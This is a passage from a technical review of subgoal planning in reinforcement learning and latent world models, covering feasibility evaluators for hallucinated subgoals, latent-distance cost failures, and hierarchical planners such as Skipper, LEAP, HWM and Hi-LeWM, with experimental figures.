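r + γ^m × V(s_m).

Here m is the number of steps the agent spends pursuing the subgoal. It stops when it arrives or when the budget runs out, so m is the smaller of D and τ. The agent's state at that point is s_m, and r is the discounted reward it collects on the way. A planner that assumes the agent will arrive replaces s_m with the subgoal and m with an estimate of the distance.

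Suppose the agent already has the sword, γ is 0.9 and the budget is eight steps. The shield is ten moves away and the monster is another ten moves from there, so the reward arrives on the twentieth move and fetching the shield is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. The proposer suggests a state in which the agent has the shield but not the sword and stands two cells from where it is now, close to where the sword used to be. From that state, the agent could collect the sword and defeat the monster in six moves, so the state's true value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A planner that assumes the agent will arrive in two moves values the plan at 0.9² × 0.59, or about 0.48, and ranks it above fetching the shield.

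In fact, D is infinite. The agent walks to the right cell but still has the sword and no shield, so it fails the test. If it is back where it started after the eight steps, the plan was worth only 0.9⁸ × 0.14, or about 0.06.

The value function's estimate of 0.59 is exactly right for an agent already in the proposed state. The error comes entirely from assuming that the agent will reach that state, so a better value function would not remove it. An impossible state also has no correct value to estimate, as with the hallucinated values in Dyna.

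### A learned distribution over arrival times

To address this, Zhao and colleagues propose adding a *feasibility evaluator* to an existing planner. This learned verifier is a small neural network that takes the agent's current state and a proposed subgoal and outputs 16 probabilities. The first 15 are the probabilities of reaching the subgoal in exactly one step, exactly two steps, and so on, and the last is the probability of taking longer or never reaching it. Adding the first eight gives the probability of reaching the subgoal within eight steps, so the same network works for different step limits.

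A single average arrival time would hide how likely the agent is to reach a subgoal in time. Suppose the agent reaches one subgoal in five steps half the time and otherwise never reaches it. If the evaluator counts "never" as 16, the average is 10.5. Another subgoal that always takes 10 or 11 steps could have the same average. With a budget of eight steps, the agent has a 50% chance of reaching the first subgoal and no chance of reaching the second. The planner can also use the arrival-time probabilities to compute the discount it needs, by averaging γ^t over the arrival times t.

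The evaluator learns from recorded steps. For each step and subgoal, it updates the estimate for the state before the step according to what came next:

- If the next state passes the subgoal's test, the arrival time is 1.
- If the episode ended without passing the test, the arrival time is infinite.
- Otherwise, the arrival time is 1 plus the estimated time from the next state.

The evaluator can learn that a subgoal is unreachable without being given labels. Suppose it initially estimates that a cell inside the wall is three steps away from every cell of open floor. Each round of updates sets the estimate for a floor cell to one more than that of a neighbouring cell, so it rises to four, then five. If the subgoal were reachable, the estimate would stop rising because some steps would reach it. No step ends inside the wall, so the estimate keeps rising until all the probability is in the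 last distance bin.

A state 20 steps away, an impossible state and a state the controller fails to reach all end up in that bin, so it doesn't separate the four kinds of failure. It is enough to decide whether to reject a subgoal now, but not whether to look for a closer one or train the controller.

### Why training on reached states is not enough

The update rule works only for subgoals that appear in the training data. Goal-seeking agents usually learn by *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a recorded step as if the agent had been aiming for a state it reached. An agent that misses its goal therefore still learns how to get to wherever it ended up.

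If the substitute goals all come from later in the same episode, every training example has a goal that the agent reached. The evaluator is never trained on a subgoal that the agent cannot reach, so nothing corrects its output for one. It may give a cell inside a wall a similar output to the open floor around it. Zhao and colleagues stress that more training of the same kind doesn't help, because it still includes no unreachable subgoals.

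Drawing goals from the whole episode, including its past, helps a little. The evaluator can then learn that an agent with the sword cannot return to a state without it. But the agent keeps the first item it picks up, so no single episode contains both a state with only the sword and a state with only the shield. An evaluator trained within episodes therefore never learns that the agent cannot go from one to the other. Short episodes also contain few pairs of distant states, so the evaluator may reject a distant subgoal that the agent could reach.

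Zhao and colleagues add two sources of training goals. *Generate* uses a subgoal from the proposer as the goal for a recorded step. This trains the evaluator on the kinds of impossible states it will meet during planning, and the examples change with the proposer, but generating them takes extra computation. *Pertask* draws the goal from any state that the agent has visited in the same task, in any episode. This pairs sword-only states with shield-only states using little extra computation, and it also supplies distant goals. *Pertask* never uses impossible states as goals, since the agent cannot have visited one, but in some experiments it still reduced errors on them.

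Because the amount of training is fixed, adding distant and impossible goals leaves the evaluator with less training on nearby reachable ones, which matter most for the next move. The standard mixture takes half its goals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the task and a quarter from the proposer.

### Skipper, LEAP and Dyna

In the main experiment, each agent trained on 50 grids of 12 by 12 cells for 1.5 million steps. The researchers then tested it on new grids, some with more lava and some with less. In each test, the agent started with neither item, at the edge furthest from the monster. Because the grids are small, the researchers could calculate the true distance between any two states and measure the evaluator's errors directly. They repeated the experiment 20 times. A second grid, RandDistShift, has no items, and the agent only has to cross the lava to a goal.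 Nothing there is irreversible, so no states are cut off and all hallucinated subgoals are impossible ones.

*Skipper* is a planner that builds a small map of candidate states. A proposer generates the states, a pruning step keeps a spread-out selection, and learned estimates of distance and reward connect them. Skipper plans a route over this map, heads for the first state on the route, and chooses again when it arrives or after eight steps. Its original estimate of reachability was often wrong for impossible and cut-off states. With the new evaluator, these errors fell significantly, Skipper chose such states less often, and it solved more of the new SwordShieldMonster grids.

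*LEAP* uses the cross-entropy method to search for a chain of subgoals that leads to the final goal, then heads for the first one. The researchers tested it on 8-by-8 SwordShieldMonster grids because it failed too often on larger ones for the results to be informative. Adding the evaluator reduced the share of hallucinated subgoals in LEAP's chains and improved LEAP's performance on new grids, much more on RandDistShift than on SwordShieldMonster.

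For Dyna, the evaluator checked each imagined next state and cancelled the update if the estimated chance of reaching that state in one step was below 5%. Dyna's value estimates became more accurate and its performance improved on both grids. The researchers measured this only on the training grids because they didn't expect a background planner to do well on new ones.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad subgoals. Skipper's best training mixture on SwordShieldMonster drew on both the same episode and other episodes, which fits that explanation because cut-off states were the main difficulty there. LEAP's best mixture on the same task used the proposer's suggestions instead. Zhao and colleagues think this mixture did best because it gave the most accurate distances to reachable subgoals, so some of LEAP's gain probably came from better distance estimates rather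 than fewer bad subgoals.

### Why chained subgoals make bad proposals worse

A chain of subgoals works only if every subgoal in it can be reached, so even a combined error rate of 8% (3% plus 5%) can make many chains fail. If bad proposals occur independently of one another, a random chain of three contains at least one bad subgoal 22% of the time, and a chain of ten does 57% of the time. LEAP used at most three subgoals per chain in these experiments because longer chains made its search worse.

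LEAP starts each search with 512 chains of subgoals and refines them over ten rounds, keeping those that appear shortest. An impossible subgoal, such as a cell halfway through a wall, can look like a shortcut, so the search tends to keep chains that contain one.

Zhao (2025) explains in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* why Skipper is less fragile than LEAP. Skipper's map for SwordShieldMonster keeps about 24 candidates, so at the same 8% rate there is an 86% chance that at least one is bad. But a bad candidate does harm only if the route goes through it, and Skipper can choose another candidate after eight steps. LEAP has no spare subgoals, so one bad subgoal spoils the whole plan.

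According to *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), a planner that searches over continuous codes without constraints can also favour codes that produce unrealistic transitions. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the planning cost and limits the number of steps between subgoals.

A program can check a chain of subgoals exactly when the rules of the environment are written down. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) tests the subgoals in order and returns the first one that no plan of a given length can reach. A planner that has only a learned model cannot get this guarantee.

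### False state claims in language-model planners

Language models that plan in words also propose subgoals that the agent cannot yet reach. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) gives the example of a household robot told to pick up a sponge from a closed cabinet. RePlan-Bot has a language model review the subgoals beforehand and add the missing step of opening the cabinet. Chi et al. (2025), in *LLMV-AgE*, check whether a language model's subgoals are feasible in the survival game Crafter and report more efficient exploration.

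A review like this can fail if the planner is wrong about the present state. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe an agent that tries to open a door, predicts that it is now open, and doesn't check. The agent then adds this false prediction to its account of the world, so the next room looks reachable. It may keep relying on the prediction even after it fails to walk through the door.

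Their method pairs the language model with a small network trained on true transitions. The tasks involve items such as the steps of a workflow, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The network first gives the language model its predictions for a shortlist of actions. The language model then chooses an action and predicts which items will change. A *consistency gate* compares the two predictions:

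agreement = (items that change in both predictions) / (items that change in at least one).

If the language model predicts that items 3 and 7 will be completed and the network predicts a change only to item 3, the agreement is one half. The action proceeds if agreement is high, and its estimated risk goes up if agreement is moderate. Low agreement triggers a message that lists the differences and prompts the language model to revise its prediction or action.

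The formula compares which items change, but not what they change to, so the agreement is still perfect when one prediction is that an item will be completed and the other is that it will fail. The gate also misses any error that the language model and the network share.

Song and Cai show that if the gate detects a share α of false predictions and the language model corrects a share β of those, the error rate falls to 1 − αβ times its original value. If both shares are 90%, about a fifth of the errors remain. The proof assumes that the gate never turns a correct prediction into a false one, so it doesn't account for the harm from false alarms.

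In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the full method cut the share of false status predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more text. But the agent succeeded in every completed episode with or without the method, so the false predictions did no measurable harm. One likely reason is that the prompt includes the true current state at every step, so an earlier false claim is unlikely to persist.

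In a live test on finding paths through a knowledge graph, false predictions did fall, from 88.8% to 79.7%, and success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, with about 75% more text. The agent probably doesn't depend much on its predictions, since it solved five in six tasks even when nearly nine in ten predictions were wrong.

In the paper's main comparison, success rose from 66.8% to 83.8%, but those figures come from a simulation of how a language model behaves. Song and Cai calibrated the simulation on five live episodes of one task and adjusted the settings for the other three tasks, so the results are weak evidence about real planners. In the simulation, false predictions fell from 20.5% to 10.8% without the correction gate and to 7.9% with it, so most of the reduction came from other parts of the method, such as showing the language model the network's predictions before it chose.

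An agent can consult the environment instead of depending on a second model. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), the agent looks up the actual state, corrects its belief and replans. This works only where the agent can inspect the relevant facts.

Correct beliefs don't guarantee good actions either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that language models in text-based grid worlds often represented the state more reliably than their behaviour suggested. A gate that corrects false claims would not fix failures in which the model already represents the state correctly.

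### Evidence outside small grids

The experiments with Skipper, LEAP and Dyna used only grids in which the agent sees the whole state, and Zhao names this as the main limitation. The new grids also followed the same local rules as the training grids. An evaluator that has learned the agent cannot drop a sword would be wrong in a world where the agent can.

The one attempt at a harder setting was inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues attached the evaluator to DreamerV2, which trains a policy on imagined experience, and tested it on Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience, but the gain was negligible. They suspect that DreamerV2's internal representation of states was still changing too much for the evaluator to adapt, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs.

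The evidence that learned models generate impossible states is better in richer environments. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks. In an unfamiliar maze, such a model may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In Pong, it may predict that the ball jumps back into play after a point. These errors occurred mostly where training data was scarce. Hansen and Wang used them to decide what data to collect next, but did not test whether rejecting the false states improves planning.

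*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested detection directly on DINO-WM's predictions for Wall and a maze task. It distinguishes states that no action could produce from states that a different action would have produced. Its detector uses only the current state and the predicted one, and it achieved an AUROC of up to 0.80. The training data contains only real transitions, but training adds random noise to the real next states and teaches the network to remove it. The network is therefore trained on false states, though artificial ones, which is consistent with the case for relabelling. The detector assesses single steps, and a distant subgoal is a harder case.

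*Dream What I Can* offers some evidence from robot manipulation that reachability matters beyond grids. It uses a learned reachability score to choose subgoals from recordings. Without that score, the robot did about as well as a policy with no subgoals. However, this result is about choosing subgoals for training, not rejecting bad proposals during planning.

Continuous states also make it harder to test whether the agent has reached a subgoal. In a grid, the agent has arrived when its state matches the subgoal exactly, but a robot arm almost never matches a proposed position exactly, so the planner needs a rule for how close counts as arriving. For DreamerV2, Zhao and colleagues based this test on the distance between internal representations and how closely the predicted values and rewards agreed. If the test is too loose, the evaluator can be trained to count a state as reached when the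 agent never entered it.

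## States that look close but cannot be reached in time

Most latent planners look for the plan whose predicted final state is closest to the goal in the latent space. This works only if the agent can travel quickly between states that are close in that space.

Two states can be close in appearance, in space or in travel time. The robot's starting cell and its charger look similar and are near each other in space, but they are ten moves apart, and only the number of moves measures how much of the trip remains. Travel time can also depend on direction. The robot can enter the closet in one move but cannot get out, while the latent distance is the same both ways.

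A planner that minimises latent distance can therefore choose a state on the wrong side of the wall. If the robot looks more like the goal picture when it stands against the wall than when it stands in the doorway, the plan that stops at the wall gets the better score.

### Latent distance in TwoRoom

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) measured how latent distance relates to real distance in TwoRoom, using the retrained copy of LeWorldModel from Singh's earlier reproduction. Singh encoded pictures of recorded positions and compared 7,140 pairs, without running a planner.

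| Straight-line distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance stops rising at about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120. The fall is only about 4%. The larger problem is that the score hardly changes over most of the arena, so an agent 100 units from its goal gets almost no guidance about which way to go.

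The planner's failures match this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

Singh also checked other possible causes. The planner looks 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the world model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. A simple linear formula recovers the agent's position from the latent state to within 1.7 units on average, so the latent state does contain that information.

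### Why position has so little influence

Squared latent distance adds up the squared differences in all 192 numbers of the latent state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, found that the directions from which a linear formula reads the agent's position contribute less than 1% of the total, so a 1% change in the rest can outweigh them. Planning with only the position directions succeeded 90.8% of the time. Planning with only the remaining directions, or with the full distance, succeeded 1.7% of the time.

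*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that states can look close but be far apart because the latent states lie near a curved surface, like a map on a crumpled sheet of paper. Two towns on either side of a fold may almost touch, although the road between them is long. Methods that use only each state's nearest neighbours could flatten the surface and recover the layout of the two rooms, but methods that preserve straight-line distances folded the rooms onto each other.

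These explanations are compatible because only the agent's position varies between TwoRoom pictures. The other 99% of the distance must therefore also depend on position, but along a curve that bends back on itself.

You et al. also mapped the cost of every position for particular goals. Within 12 pixels of one goal, latent distance ranked positions well (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest path), but over the whole arena the correlation for the same goal was −0.17. The maps contain false basins, regions far from the goal where the cost is lower than in the surrounding area. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in one place far from the goal.

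### Replacing only the planner's cost

Singh then kept the world model and the search unchanged and tried two other costs. *Decoded position* uses the linear formula to turn both latent states into positions and measures the straight-line distance between them. The *learned step count* comes from a small network that takes two latent states from the same recording and predicts how many steps separated them. Each success rate below covers 50 tasks. The last column divides the cost for pairs on opposite sides of the wall by the cost for pairs in the same room that are the same straight-line distance apart.

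| Cost | Goals 25 recorded steps away | Goals 100 recorded steps away | Relative cost of crossing the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 94% | 26% | 0.96 |
| Decoded position | 92% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Learned step count | 98% | 98% | 1.24 |

The distant tasks allowed 150 steps. With only 50, the planner still reached 92% of the distant goals when it used the learned step count, compared with 20% when it used latent distance.

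Singh concludes that a planning cost should measure travel time, because planning works better with the learned step count than with decoded position, even though the step count predicts spatial distance less accurately. But on distant goals, the step count led to 49 successes and decoded position to 44, a difference that could be due to chance. Decoded position ignores the wall completely, yet it accounts for most of the improvement. One likely reason is that successful trips usually took 24 to 49 steps, so a 25-step plan covers at least half the route and the planner can often find the door.

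Li, Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the wall was not the main problem. The planner that used latent distance reached only 10% of distant goals in the same room and 4% of those across the wall. Singh's earlier study, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found no consistent effect of the wall. When distances were matched, one version of the model reached same-room goals 39 percentage points more often than goals across the wall, but another version reached them 6 points less often.

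### When the learned cost does worse

With the original released LeWorldModel weights, the ranking of the two replacement costs reversed. The planner reached 14% of the distant goals using latent distance, 34% using the learned step count and 70% using decoded position.

Singh attributes this to the step-count network being trained on encodings of real pictures but used on predicted latent states. With Singh's own world model, the predicted states were so similar to the encodings that the network's average error rose by only 3%, from 12.5 to 12.9 steps. With the released weights, it rose by 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. A linear formula tends to lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

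This may not be the whole explanation. The 34% comes from a second version of the network, which Singh also trained on predicted states. Its average error on them was 8.2 steps, lower than that of the network that reached 98% with the other world model. Even when the average error is low, a planner that searches for low step counts may still find the few states whose counts are far too low.

The study covers one environment and four sets of weights, each from a single training run. Success on distant goals was 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%, and the rank correlation between latent and real distance fell in the same order (0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42). Singh warns that the four models also differ in how much history they take as input and how they receive actions, so the cause of the poor latent distances is unknown.

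Other studies support the central result. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a similar step-count network for each of three LeWorldModel training runs, without using any test episodes. Success on distant goals rose from 7.0% to 96.7%, and from 32.7% to 84.0% with another world model, PLDM. A network trained on shuffled step counts never succeeded. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, a learned value function solved nearly all TwoRoom tasks at the shorter distance with each of several planners.

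The learned cost depends heavily on the recordings used to train it. In a further test by Li, Wang and colleagues, training only on pairs up to 50 steps apart gave 36.7% success, compared with 97.5% for pairs from whole episodes. When the recordings rarely included trips through the doorway, success was zero, and adding more of these trips raised it to 100%. Rotating the wall made the method fail, while moving the door along the wall reduced success by less.

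### Measuring distance through neighbouring states

You and colleagues avoid training a new network. Their cost follows the curved surface instead of cutting across it:

1. Encode a random sample of training pictures.
2. Link two latent states if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and label the link with its length.
3. Calculate the shortest path between every pair of states in this graph.
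4. During planning, attach the predicted state and the goal to their four nearest graph states each, and use the length of the shortest path between them as the cost.

If the predicted state and the goal are close neighbours, the planner uses ordinary latent distance. Most of the computation happens before planning, so each search takes at most 7% longer.

The table gives success on the most distant goals in each task. The last two columns use the true simulator instead of the learned predictions, on a smaller set of 100 tasks. Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm.

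| Task | Latent distance | Graph distance | Latent distance, true simulator | Graph distance, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher | 81% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Cube | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| PushT | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

This experiment helps explain why perfect predictions did not improve TwoRoom planning in the tests by Gao and colleagues, where latent distance still guided the search. Here, changing only the cost function let the planner solve every TwoRoom task with the true simulator. With learned predictions, keeping the old cost function but evaluating four times as many candidates raised success by at most 3.2 points on any task.

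PushT remains difficult even with the graph and perfect predictions. You et al. suggest that contact is the reason. A gripper that just misses a cube looks almost identical to one that holds it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder places the two states side by side, no path through the graph will separate them. The links also work in both directions, so the graph cannot represent steps that the agent cannot undo. The start and goal pictures came from episodes used to train the world model, so how well the method handles unfamiliar places is unknown.

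### RC-aux: asking whether the goal is reachable in time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) change the world model itself in *Predictive but Not Plannable*. Their method, RC-aux, continues LeWorldModel's training with two additions. The model learns to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, and a small extra network learns to estimate whether the agent can get from one latent state to another within a given number of steps.

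The training labels come from recordings. Take two states from the same recording, the second Δ steps after the first, and draw a budget of h steps at random. The label is

1 if h ≥ Δ, and 0 if h < Δ.

For two states 12 steps apart, the label is 1 with a budget of 15 steps and 0 with a budget of 8. Training also includes pairs of states from different recordings, which are always labeled 0.

The zeros for pairs from the same recording are essential because they give the same pair different labels for different budgets, so the network has to use the budget. Without them, every pair from one recording would have the label 1 and every pair from two recordings the label 0. The network could then label every pair correctly by recognising which states belong to the same recording, and ignore the budget. It might predict that the agent can cross to the far side of a wall in one step, only because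 the agent got there later in that recording.

Some labels are still wrong. If the recorded agent took a detour, Δ is larger than the number of steps the agent needed. States from different recordings can be labeled 0 even when they are one step apart, which must happen sometimes when all the recordings come from the same two rooms.

The planner can use the network's answers to adjust its cost:

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² × max(m, 1 − λR).

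R is the highest estimated chance, over the plan's intermediate states, that the agent can reach the goal from that state in the steps left. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and m is a small number that keeps the cost above zero. If λ is 0.85, a plan with a squared distance of 4 and an R of 0 keeps its cost of 4, while a plan with a squared distance of 6 and an R of 0.9 has its cost cut from 6 to about 1.4. The planner chooses the second plan, although it ends farther from the goal in the latent space.

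Li, Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Wall and TwoRoom. The first four rows use the old planning cost.

| Version | Wall | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of extra training, no changes | 52.8% | 84.8% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Reachability labels only | 60.0% | 92.4% |
| Both | 74.8% | 93.2% |
| Both, with the new planning cost | 83.6% | 98.0% |

Success on Wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%, and retraining accounted for 22 of those 31 points before the planner's cost was changed. Multi-step prediction alone also helped more on Wall than reachability labels alone, so better reachability estimates explain only part of the gain. Success rose by 4.4 points on Reacher and 3.2 on Cube, less than the variation between groups of test episodes, and did not improve on PushT.

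The comparison also includes earlier results for DINO-WM, which reached 96% on Wall and 100% on TwoRoom with plain latent distance and a pretrained image encoder. Latent distance is therefore more misleading in some models than in others, although test conditions may differ. DINO-WM is more than twice as large as the RC-aux model and takes far longer to score plans.

If the agent cannot reach the goal within the planning horizon, an accurate network gives every plan an R near zero, so a planner using the new cost has to rely on latent distance. One way around this is to give the planner a nearer target.

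### Hi-LeWM: a good final prediction and a useless subgoal

Latent distance is most reliable at short range, so it should work well with subgoals. *Mind the Gap*, from July 2026, tested this by adding a second level of planning to LeWorldModel. The resulting system, Hi-LeWM, leaves the original model and planner unchanged and adds a coarse world model that predicts the effect of a *macro-action*. Each macro-action is a code of 32 numbers that summarises a chunk of ordinary actions.

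Hi-LeWM's upper level uses the cross-entropy method to search for macro-actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the original planner. On PushT, planning toward these subgoals lowered the success rate from 52.7% to 38.7% when the goal was 50 steps away.

To find out why, the researchers had the coarse model predict two subgoals in a row, once using the macro-actions from the recording and once using those the search had chosen. They compared each prediction with the corresponding state in the recording, the second of which was the goal.

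| Macro-actions | Error of first subgoal | Error of final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The recorded macro-actions led to the goal, but the model predicted that they would end 0.216 away from it. The search found other macro-actions that the model predicted would end about 20 times closer, so they scored much better on the planner's cost than a plan known to work. But their first subgoal was more than four times as far from the recorded route.

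This can happen because the cost depends only on the final prediction. The search can choose a first macro-action with a very strange predicted result if a second one then brings the prediction to the goal. Most combinations of 32 numbers do not correspond to any chunk of actions in the training data, so the coarse model's predictions for them are guesses.

The generated subgoals looked blurred when decoded into pictures, and the agent often failed to reach anything like them, although the lower planner succeeded 73.3% of the time with true subgoals. This suggests that the large error in the first subgoal did not come from the search finding a different route that worked, which would have made the error harmless.

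The error table doesn't explain every failure. The 38.7% success rate comes from the best setting, which planned only one macro-action at a time and so had no intermediate prediction to neglect. With two macro-actions and the same lower-level settings, success was 35.3%. With one macro-action, the search may instead have produced a subgoal that resembled the goal but was too far away for the lower planner to reach.

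### Searching near familiar macro-actions

The researchers then restricted the search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data. They encoded action sequences from the recordings and stored them in a bank. Each candidate started as a random entry from the bank, and the search could add only a small adjustment to it. The restricted search produced sharper subgoals that the agent could follow more closely.

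In the table, "replanned" means the upper level repeatedly chose a new subgoal, and "fixed list" means it chose all its subgoals at the start. Each figure is the best result across the settings tested.

| PushT planner | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner, no subgoals | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Free search, replanned | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Restricted search, replanned | 48.7% | 32.7% |
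| Free search, fixed list | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Restricted search, fixed list | 64.0% | 22.0% |
| True subgoals | 73.3% | not reported |

At 50 steps, restricting the search raised success with a fixed list of subgoals by 22 points, to above the original planner's rate and within 10 points of the rate with the true subgoals. With replanning, success remained slightly below the original planner's. At 75 steps, replanning worked better than a fixed list, probably because a long list of subgoals goes out of date. The lead over the original planner may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried eight settings for the restricted search at each of these distances and only three for the original planner.

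The restriction can also exclude useful macro-actions. On the cube task, it lowered success on the most distant goals from 58.7% to 42.7% when planning used two macro-actions and replanning, but it made little difference with one macro-action.

### Hierarchical planners whose subgoals helped

Hi-LeWM's design comes from HWM, the planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, where subgoals worked well. On a real Franka robot arm, V-JEPA-2-AC without subgoals never picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere. With HWM's subgoals, it succeeded in 70% of 50 trials. In the hardest mazes, subgoals raised the success rate from 44% to 83%.

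The PushT results are the most useful comparison because the two planners performed almost equally well without subgoals. HWM used DINO-WM as its lower level.

| Distance to goal | HWM's lower level alone | HWM | LeWorldModel alone | Hi-LeWM, free search, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 89% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 50 steps | 55% | 78% | 52.7% | 38.7% |
| 75 steps | 17% | 61% | 18.0% | 15.3% |

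HWM already limits its search using a store of the last 4,096 macro-actions from training. It starts the search from their average and spread, and keeps each number in a candidate macro-action between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values. This limit is looser than Hi-LeWM's bank, because numbers that are each within range can still form a combination unlike those in training.

HWM's macro-actions are also smaller on some tasks, with four numbers on the Franka arm and eight in the maze. When HWM varied the size on the Franka arm, macro-actions with fewer than four numbers could not produce valid plans. With many more than four, the plans were still valid, but the subgoals became harder for the lower planner to reach. However, Hi-LeWM also tried macro-actions with only eight numbers, and success did not improve, so size alone does not explain the gap.

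The models also differ in capacity. HWM's upper-level model for PushT has 75 million parameters, while the parts added in Hi-LeWM have 12.5 million. The Hi-LeWM paper cautions that its results apply to a small, frozen model and not to hierarchical planning in general. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

The lower planner may also have had more room to improve on the Franka arm. To pick up a cup, the arm must first move away from its final position, and a planner that minimises distance to the goal is biased against that move. With a hand-made image of the grasp as a subgoal, V-JEPA-2-AC succeeded 80% of the time without HWM, so the world model could handle each half of the task. HWM's predicted subgoals provided most of the benefit of the hand-made ones.

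*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) changes the space in which the upper levels measure distance. HWM uses one latent space for all its levels, while H-JEPA learns a separate one for each. In one test, a four-legged robot has to walk to a place in a maze. A detailed latent state includes the position of its legs, so the robot can be in the right place and still look far from the goal. H-JEPA's upper levels predict further ahead, where leg movements are unpredictable, so they learn to leave out the legs' position and keep the robot's location.

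Success in this maze rose from 18% without subgoals to 73% with three levels, nearly twice HWM's rate. Success was only 21% or 22% when the same model's upper levels were used just to score plans, without subgoals, so the better distances helped mainly when combined with subgoals. The three-level model did poorly on PushT. Zhang and colleagues think this is because PushT's recordings are short, which left it with only 58% of the training examples.

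### Learning subgoals from recordings instead of searching

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaces HWM's upper-level search with a small trained network. The network takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and produces the input HWM's coarse model needs to predict the next subgoal. Training penalises the network if any predicted state along the way differs from the recorded one, so it can't ignore the intermediate states as Hi-LeWM's search did. The world models and the lower planner stay the same.

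| Task | Search (HWM) | Learned subgoals | Evenly spaced latent subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 51.3% | 70.4% | 4.7% |
| Four rooms | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 35.3% | 71.1% | 0% |
| PushT | 48.7% | 48.7% | 1.3% |

The last column shows the subgoals a planner gets when it treats the latent space as if it were flat. They lie on a straight line between the latent states of the start and the goal, and that line probably passes through points that match no real state.

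HWM's search in this comparison already kept its macro-actions within the range seen in training, but that limit was not enough to find the best subgoals. The learned network did better even when Xiang and Liu made it choose from the same four-number macro-actions as the search. It reached 73.3% on the cube task, compared with 48.0% for the search with the same world model. These figures come from one world model and a fixed set of 50 tasks.

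Learned subgoals also made the upper level more than 100 times faster, but whole tests ran only 1.3 to 4.4 times faster because the lower planner still takes most of the time. Each task also requires suitable recordings and 7 to 32 minutes of training. On PushT, LeWorldModel without subgoals reached 46.7% in the same test, only two points below both hierarchical planners.

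## Reachable subgoals that do not help or do harm

Even if the robot's proposer suggests only real cells that the controller can reach in time, the robot may never charge, or may do damage on the way. A reachability check tests only whether the robot can get to the subgoal.

Such a check misses three faults. A subgoal may bring the robot no closer to the goal. For example, the bottom left corner is 12 moves from the charger, but the robot started only 10 moves away. A subgoal may also lead to a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal, such as the closet whose door locks behind the robot. Or a subgoal may lead to the goal but cause harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose a vase stands in the doorway and the robot knocks it over on the way through. The robot is rewarded only for reaching the charger, so the plan is worth 0.39 whether or not the vase breaks.

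An accurate value function would show that the corner (worth 0.31) and the closet (worth 0) are worse than the start (worth 0.39). But it estimates the same incomplete reward, so it would not count the broken vase as harm unless someone first decided that the vase matters and added it to the reward.

### Subgoal search in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled floor until each one stands on a target square. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, used it to test kSubS, an early planner with a learned proposer. The proposer learns from recordings of solved puzzles to predict the state *k* moves further on, with *k* set to 4 for Sokoban. A value function learns from the same recordings to estimate how many moves remain. The best-first version works as follows:

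1. Take the highest-valued state found so far.
2. Have the proposer suggest up to four subgoals from it.
3. Drop any subgoal that the player cannot reach within four moves. For Sokoban, an exact search using the game's rules checks this.
4. Score the remaining subgoals and add them to the list.
5. Repeat until a subgoal solves the puzzle or the budget runs out.

On 12-by-12 boards with four boxes, kSubS solved 66% of puzzles after looking at 50 states, while best-first search over single moves solved 15%. After 5,000 states, kSubS had solved 93% and best-first search 83%.

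Czechowski and colleagues also measured the proposals themselves on 10 by 10 boards, which are small enough to calculate the true number of moves to the solution. Just over 65% of the subgoals brought the solution closer, 17% moved away from it, and 5% were dead ends. The remaining one in eight or so presumably left the distance unchanged. Because these are true distances, the 17% are real losses, unlike the robot's necessary walk away from its charger, which looks like a loss only when distance is measured in a straight line.

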